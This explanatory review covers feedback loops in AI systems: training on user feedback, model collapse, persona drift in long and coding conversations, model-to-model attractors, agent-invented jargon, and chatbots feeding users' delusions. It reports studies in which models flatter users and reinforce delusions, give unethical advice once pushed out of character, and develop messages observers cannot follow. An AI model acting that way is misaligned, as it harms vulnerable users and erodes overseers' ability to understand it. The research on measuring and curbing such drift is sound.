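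When no such report is available, models may learn more safely from users' complaints than from their thanks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, used conversations in which dissatisfied users outnumbered satisfied ones by more than two to one. They used each answer that had displeased a user as a bad example and a new answer from the current model as the good one. After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a test of realistic tasks rose from 48.7 to 51.1. A rival method, which used answers that had pleased users as the good examples and the model's new answers as the bad ones, lowered the score to 37.9. The researchers suggest that its fixed set of good answers became outdated as the model changed.

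*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to stop one user's taste from becoming everyone's default. The method splits each piece of feedback into parts. A factual correction changes the model's normal behaviour, while a request for a kitchen analogy trains a separate component that controls when to use one. The method does not train on unrelated requests, such as one for a poem. The paper reports strong results on two tests of learning from feedback. A similar separation might have helped with the goblins, since a joke that suits a playful personality is a poor default for everyone else.

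None of these three studies followed a model through months of updates. Four of the five lives with Kongsilp's improved judge would also have looked successful if the experiment had stopped after two weeks.

### Training on text from earlier models

Model outputs also return to training more slowly, through pretraining data. People publish text that models wrote, and developers collect it to train new models. Each generation's writing may then become less varied, a possibility researchers call "model collapse".

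Chance alone can cause some loss of variety. Suppose a phrase appears in one document in 10,000 and a model reproduces this rate exactly. If the next model trains only on 10,000 documents written by the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. The new model would then have no example to learn from, and later rounds would not bring the phrase back.

Common habits can grow in the same loop. Suppose that models use a certain word twice as often as their training text does, and let h be the share of each new corpus that people wrote without any influence from models. If f is the word's rate in the current corpus, relative to its original rate among people, then in the next corpus

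new f = h + (1 − h) × 2f

If people write 90% of the corpus, the word's frequency settles at about 1.1 times its original level. If they write 60%, it settles at 3 times the original level, and if they write 50% or less, it keeps rising as long as models keep doubling it. Developers filter and mix their data in ways this calculation leaves out, but it shows why a steady supply of human text can limit a habit.

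### Words that people pick up from models

The calculation assumes that models do not change how people write. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* that models affect how people speak. They identified words that GPT models add when they edit human text, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", and counted them in 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation, where speakers could not paste in a chatbot's sentences.

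The study estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words whose use had followed the same pattern before the chatbot's release. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than estimated. The increase was smaller in education and business podcasts, and there was no increase in sports podcasts.

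The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of several things, the chatbot randomly used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The test came soon after the game, so it does not show how long the effect lasts.

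Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training data. In the earlier calculation, where people write 60% of the corpus, if people's use of the word moves a tenth of the way towards the models' rate, the word settles at nearly 7 times its original rate instead of 3 times. Nobody has yet traced a word from a model into people's speech and back into a later model, so this last step remains a prediction.

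"Delve" also shows that such a loop can reverse. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology and 30% below it in business. By then, the press and social media had made the word known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues think both changes contributed. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their expected levels.

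## What changes in a model's behaviour during a long conversation

Feedback loops that run through training take hours or months, because each round has to change the model's weights. A conversation contains a much faster loop, in which each of the model's replies becomes part of the context for its next one and the user reads it before writing again. The model's behaviour can therefore change within an hour while its weights stay the same. Persona drift is researchers' term for a model's gradual movement away from its usual character. It may happen because the user raises subjects that call for a different kind of reply, or because the model has tendencies that any long conversation would bring out. It may also arise only from the way the two respond to each other.

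### Measuring distance from the Assistant

To study drift, researchers need a measure of how far a model is from its usual character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built one from the internal activity of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a lawyer, a bard and a ghost. In each role it answered 240 questions under five different prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the model's activity over the answers that fitted the role, then did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the direction

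axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity across the roles

The further a reply's activity lies along this axis, the more Assistant-like the model is at that moment. The axis was close to the direction in which the roles differed most, with consultants and reviewers near the Assistant's end and ghosts and bards near the other.

Pushing a model's activity along the axis changed its behaviour. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and maker. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. When they pushed further, it began to pray to the god of the code. The same direction also affected base models, as the selection view predicts. Pushing them towards the Assistant made them produce more text in the voice of therapists and consultants and less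 about religious purpose.

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant throughout conversations about programming or writing, but drifted much further away when the user talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed philosophy about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user.

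The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant. Confessions of distress and demands that the model describe its own experience moved it away. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. That would give the user a large share of the responsibility, but their calculation did not include the model's previous position as a possible cause. The latest message may also be a reaction to what the model has just written, since users who tell a chatbot that they can feel something else happening have often been encouraged by its replies.

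A model that has drifted from its Assistant persona can return to it later in the same conversation. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker who sells inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, its activity returned to the Assistant's range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

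### Holding a model in place

If drift along the axis causes bad behaviour, preventing the drift should reduce it. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. Let h be the model's activity, v the axis scaled to length 1, and τ the minimum:

new h = h + max(τ − h · v, 0) v

The formula changes the activity only when it falls below the minimum, adding just enough of v to raise it to τ. The researchers set τ near the Assistant's average position and applied the cap in several layers at once. On prompts that told Qwen and Llama to play harmful characters, the cap cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

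They also replayed some conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user came to believe that he was developing a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're touching the edges of something real." When they replayed the same user messages with the cap in place, Qwen's replies hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. So the user's messages alone were not enough to produce the harmful replies.

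Distance from the Assistant is only a rough warning sign, however. In a separate test, it correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), and angel and demon personas were about equally far away, although the demon gave more harmful answers. None of the three models was a leading one, and none used reasoning. Internal readings can still help users. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports an experiment with 246 people that displayed a chatbot's internal scores for traits such as sycophancy and toxicity. Participants became better at predicting and judging the chatbot's behaviour, especially when the display changed with every turn.

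### Fading instructions, earlier replies and agreement

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for drift. The simplest is that the model gives less attention to its early instructions as the conversation grows. The total amount of attention is fixed, so each new token reduces the share left for the others. Suppose an instruction has 100 tokens, and each gets ten times as much attention as an ordinary token. After 1,000 tokens of conversation, the instruction gets half of the total. After 20,000, it gets less than 5%. Li and others (2024) proposed this explanation after finding drift within eight rounds of conversation, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026).

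Fading attention could explain why a model forgets a role that a user assigned at the start, but not the drift in Lu and colleagues' therapy and philosophy conversations. The models in those conversations had no opening instructions, and the Assistant's character was in their weights, which do not change as a conversation gets longer.

The model's own replies may also act as evidence about its character. Once it has promised a lonely user that it will always be there, the conversation looks like one with a devoted companion, so the model becomes more likely to reply as such a companion would. As with the invented coin flips, though, this alone would not make a model that followed Bayes's rule drift in a consistent direction. Some conversations might turn mystical by chance while others stayed dull, but the average would not move unless something else favoured one direction, such as pressure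 from the user or a bias in how the model reads its own text.

A model's tendency to agree with the user could supply that pressure. Training on human preferences tends to make models agreeable, and the GPT-4o update took this to an extreme. Leins and colleagues cite evidence that more conversational context can make a model agree more. Each concession may also encourage the user to press harder. In Lu and colleagues' philosophy conversations, simulated users complained that the model was still hedging, and its next replies hedged less. If agreement were the main cause, a user who wanted a plain, cautious assistant should be able to move a model back just as easily.

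Leins and colleagues tested how much reminders could reduce drift. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which four models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The same models rated how strongly the symptoms came across. Repeating the whole description of the student reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. When a second model wrote specific instructions about which symptoms to strengthen or tone down, the rate fell by 87%.

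If fading attention were the only cause, repeating the description might be expected to work better than that. But each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, and each conversation had reminders before at most five of the model's 14 replies. The 87% may also overstate how well the specific instructions worked, because the second model saw the same ratings that the researchers used to measure drift. These models were also losing an assigned character, perhaps by sliding back towards the Assistant. The models in the therapy conversations were moving away from the Assistant, so a remedy for one kind of drift may not work for the other.

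### Drift in long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short compared with a day's work by a programming agent. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers, mostly software work with Claude Code and Codex. At various points they copied the session so far, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it resembled a typical assistant's.

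For example, a model asked for its favourite programming language after filler might say that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might answer "Python" and praise the quick feedback. The main comparison put the same 1,242-turn session in the context of 23 models. The real session lowered the scores of 17 models by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 0.83 points on average, while Claude Opus 4.1's barely changed. Because the session was the same, these differences must come largely from the models. But most of the models were continuing a transcript that a Claude model had written, so the test does not show how far each would drift in a session of its own.

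Long sessions eventually fill the context window, and the software then replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by only −0.03 points on average, so removing the older text did little to restore the model's usual manner. The gap was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and shrank slightly afterwards. Most tests included only about 30,000 characters of the session, which could have hidden a slow build-up, but tests with the full text showed the same pattern.

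Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect. The models apparently responded to the presence of real programming work, regardless of its history, so "drift" may be a misleading name for a change that happens early and then persists. This would also explain why compaction has so little effect, since a summary of a coding session is still about coding.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points, but even the direction of the gap varied between judges from different companies. The judges' scores were more consistent on which models changed most. Later tests in September 2026 found a large gap for Claude Opus 5 (1.20 points), almost none for GPT-6 and an intermediate gap for Claude Fable 5.1.

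These results don't necessarily conflict with the stability that Lu and colleagues found in programming conversations. Lu's team measured the model's internal activity while it helped with code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. Naming a favourite language is also a much milder change than encouraging a delusion. The practical effects were mixed. After real sessions, some Claude models more often ignored an instruction to reply with a single bare command, and several models from different companies wrote much longer answers. When models continued the same task with tools, the real session helped, probably because it contained useful details of the work.

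An exchange of about 78 tokens returned nearly all the models to their usual manner. It contained a reminder that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, followed by an example of a bare command. This is good evidence that the change is reversible, though a model that has just been told it has no preferences will naturally deny having a favourite language. On other formatting tasks, an exchange that did not mention the model's character worked equally well.

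### Conversations between models

Removing the human from the conversation is one way to see what the models contribute. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so the result reflected how the models discussed the topic more than the topic itself.

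When two copies of the same model talked to each other, their replies started out much like those of other pairs but moved towards a region typical of that model. The researchers call these regions attractors. The pattern persisted when the researchers stopped assigning sides in the debate, and repeated runs of selected conversations ended in similar places. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented unusually often on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 was the most argumentative. No user steered the models there, so these endpoints are good evidence that the weights influence where a long conversation goes.

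With two different models, Ko and Geiping could measure how far each moved towards its partner:

pull = movement towards the partner's usual endpoint / distance between the two usual endpoints

A pull of 0 means the model ended no closer to its partner's endpoint, and 1 means it reached that endpoint. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. How much a model changes therefore depends on its partner and on how easily its partner influences it. The models also moved in other directions, so some pairs may have reached places neither model would reach with a copy of itself. But random differences between runs would look the same, and embeddings with 384 dimensions allow many such differences.

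The best-known attractor appeared when Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other. Ko and Geiping recount that in about 90% or more of these conversations, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended with symbols and very few words. Scott Alexander suggested that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. If every reply were 5% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be over four times as effusive as the first. Not every tendency grows like this. When Ko and Geiping's models had no assigned side, their opinions settled at different levels and did not become steadily more extreme.

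A copy of the model is also an unusual conversation partner because it shares all the model's biases and so is unlikely to correct them. A person would probably change the subject if they got tired of talking about cosmic unity.

### Words that agents invent together

Larger groups can develop shared vocabularies. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, written by Quadir for City St George's, University of London, describes an earlier study in which groups of language models settled on common conventions just by interacting. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения* reports that agents developed "surreal dialects" in a 2026 experiment by the New York company Emergence, though nobody had asked them to invent a language. The experiment consisted of eight simulated societies of ten agents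 each, in which the agents managed resources, built tools and voted. Seven societies each used one developer's models, and the eighth used a mixture. Most ran for 16 days.

ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí* quotes one Claude agent's line in English: "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the line apparently meant that the paper became more accurate with each of three reviews. Agents in the Mistral society repeated one phrase nearly 5,000 times, about the ledger remembering people. The agents used familiar words in strange ways, as in the language drift that comes from reinforcement learning, but they could pass on new meanings through messages and saved memories without further training.

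Emergence had other language models judge whether a technically trained observer could understand the general meaning of each message. They judged 40% of messages opaque in the Gemini society, 35% in OpenAI's and 30% in Claude's. Mediafax's *Chatboții IA au dezvoltat un limbaj secret, imposibil de înțeles de oameni* gives higher figures for the first days, about 55%, 50% and over 40%, and reports that the Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly easy to understand. ČT24 reports that conversations became harder to follow the longer they went on, which is difficult to reconcile with the higher early figures. The Insider reports that the researchers do not regard shared jargon as proof that the agents were hiding anything.

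The differences between societies suggest that the choice of model matters, but only one society per developer consisted entirely of that developer's models. If one agent happens to coin a catchy phrase and nine others copy it, the whole society's score changes. Running several societies per model would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

*GlossoGen* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which agents had to handle an emergency while each knew only part of the situation. Agents with capable enough models developed new, non-English languages when they had a limited budget for messages, which pushed them to be brief, and a chance to review their performance afterwards, which let them agree on meanings. New agents could learn these languages, sometimes even when their models were too weak to create one. Pressure to be brief doesn't explain everything in Emergence's societies,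 since "cold hands" is about as long as "reviewers".

### Conversations that feed delusions

The most serious reports concern people who came to believe, over long conversations, that a chatbot was conscious or that they had made a great discovery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from people who reported psychological harm. Many had come to see the chatbot as sentient or as having a hidden superintelligence, and some had formed strong romantic or friendly bonds with it. Chatbots had used certain conversational tactics with all of these people, and conversations with these tactics were twice as long as those without. The tactics may have kept people talking, but any given tactic is also more likely to appear in a longer conversation.

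Logs like these can also be used to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 conversation histories from 12,591 turns of transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. It then tested current models on these histories for 16 kinds of behaviour linked to such spirals. The models still showed these behaviours. Because the histories came from other conversations, the test is better evidence of how a model behaves once a spiral is under way than of whether that model would have started one.

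A formal model helps to separate the user's reasoning from the chatbot's influence. Suppose a user gives even odds to a false theory and asks a chatbot for evidence. The chatbot reports only findings that favour the theory, each of which seems twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. After seven reports, the odds are 128 to 1, and the user is over 99% sure. The user follows Bayes's rule at each step but wrongly assumes that the chatbot would have reported contrary findings too.

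*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated conversations between a user and a chatbot and counted how often the user spiraled, meaning became more than 99% sure of something false. The rate rose with the chatbot's sycophancy. Chatbots that invented evidence without trying to please the user could also cause spirals, but those that invented it to please the user caused more. A Bayesian who starts from even odds and knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its evidence would reach 99% certainty in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, so much higher rates require the user to misjudge the chatbot. The simulation shows that users can spiral even without flawed reasoning, though it doesn't show that real users reason this well.

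None of this work estimates how common delusional spirals are. The logs contain real cases, but they came from people who had already reported harm, and the rates in the simulation depend on settings the researchers chose. Researchers would need a random sample of users, including those who came to no harm. They would also need to know what people believed beforehand, since some would have developed delusions without a chatbot.

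### Drift and ordinary chance

A model can give different answers to the same question without any drift. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to two small models many times at a temperature of 0, which should always select the most likely token. The number of distinct answers was still 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, which would be about seven and three distinct answers in 30 runs. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was different. Nicholson compared only the wording, so many of these answers may have meant the same thing.

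The paper calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", but it has no consistent direction and can occur without a conversation. Persona drift is a change in the average. Suppose a model's position on the Assistant Axis varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and 15 turns of conversation lower the average by 0.3. Nobody could detect that drop in a single transcript, but averaging over 100 independent conversations reduces the uncertainty to 0.1, which makes the drop detectable.

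Small chance differences can also grow during a conversation. If the model happens to write something unusually intimate in its second reply, the user may respond in kind, and two conversations that began identically can end very differently. Researchers should therefore report both the average change in behaviour and the spread between runs. If the spread grows while average behaviour stays the same, that would suggest the conversation is amplifying chance differences without pushing the model in any one direction overall.

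### An experiment to apportion the causes

Existing studies vary the subject, the model or the conversation partner, but they seldom separate the effect of the user's words from that of the model's own. To do so, a researcher could take a conversation in which a model has drifted and make four versions of it. One would be unchanged. The other three would replace the user's earlier messages, the model's earlier replies, or both with neutral text of the same length and with the same facts. The model would then answer the same new message many times after each version. The table shows made-up results, with drift in arbitrary units.

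| User's earlier messages | Model's earlier replies | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0 |
| Original | Neutral | 20 |
| Neutral | Original | 10 |
| Original | Original | 45 |

Here the user's messages account for 20 units of the change, the model's replies account for 10, and the remaining 15 appear only when both are present. Repeating the test with several models would show how much of the change depends on the weights. Adding a fresh copy of the opening instructions would show how much comes from fading attention to the originals.

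This would still miss part of the loop, because the user might have written those messages only in response to the model's drift. To measure that part, the researcher could let simulated users talk with an ordinary model and with one held near the Assistant by activation capping, then give each set of user messages to an ordinary model as a fixed script. If the messages written to the capped model caused less drift, the difference would be the effect of the model's replies on the user. Volunteers could repeat the experiment on a harmless subject, such as whether a chatbot has a favourite colour, to check that real people react as simulated users do.

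To test whether the drift lasts, the researcher could follow each conversation with an ordinary programming question, a compaction or a new chat, and include saved notes in half of the new chats. A new chat without notes should start from the model's usual character, since the model's weights have not changed. If the chats with notes started closer to where the old conversation ended, the notes would be preserving the drift.
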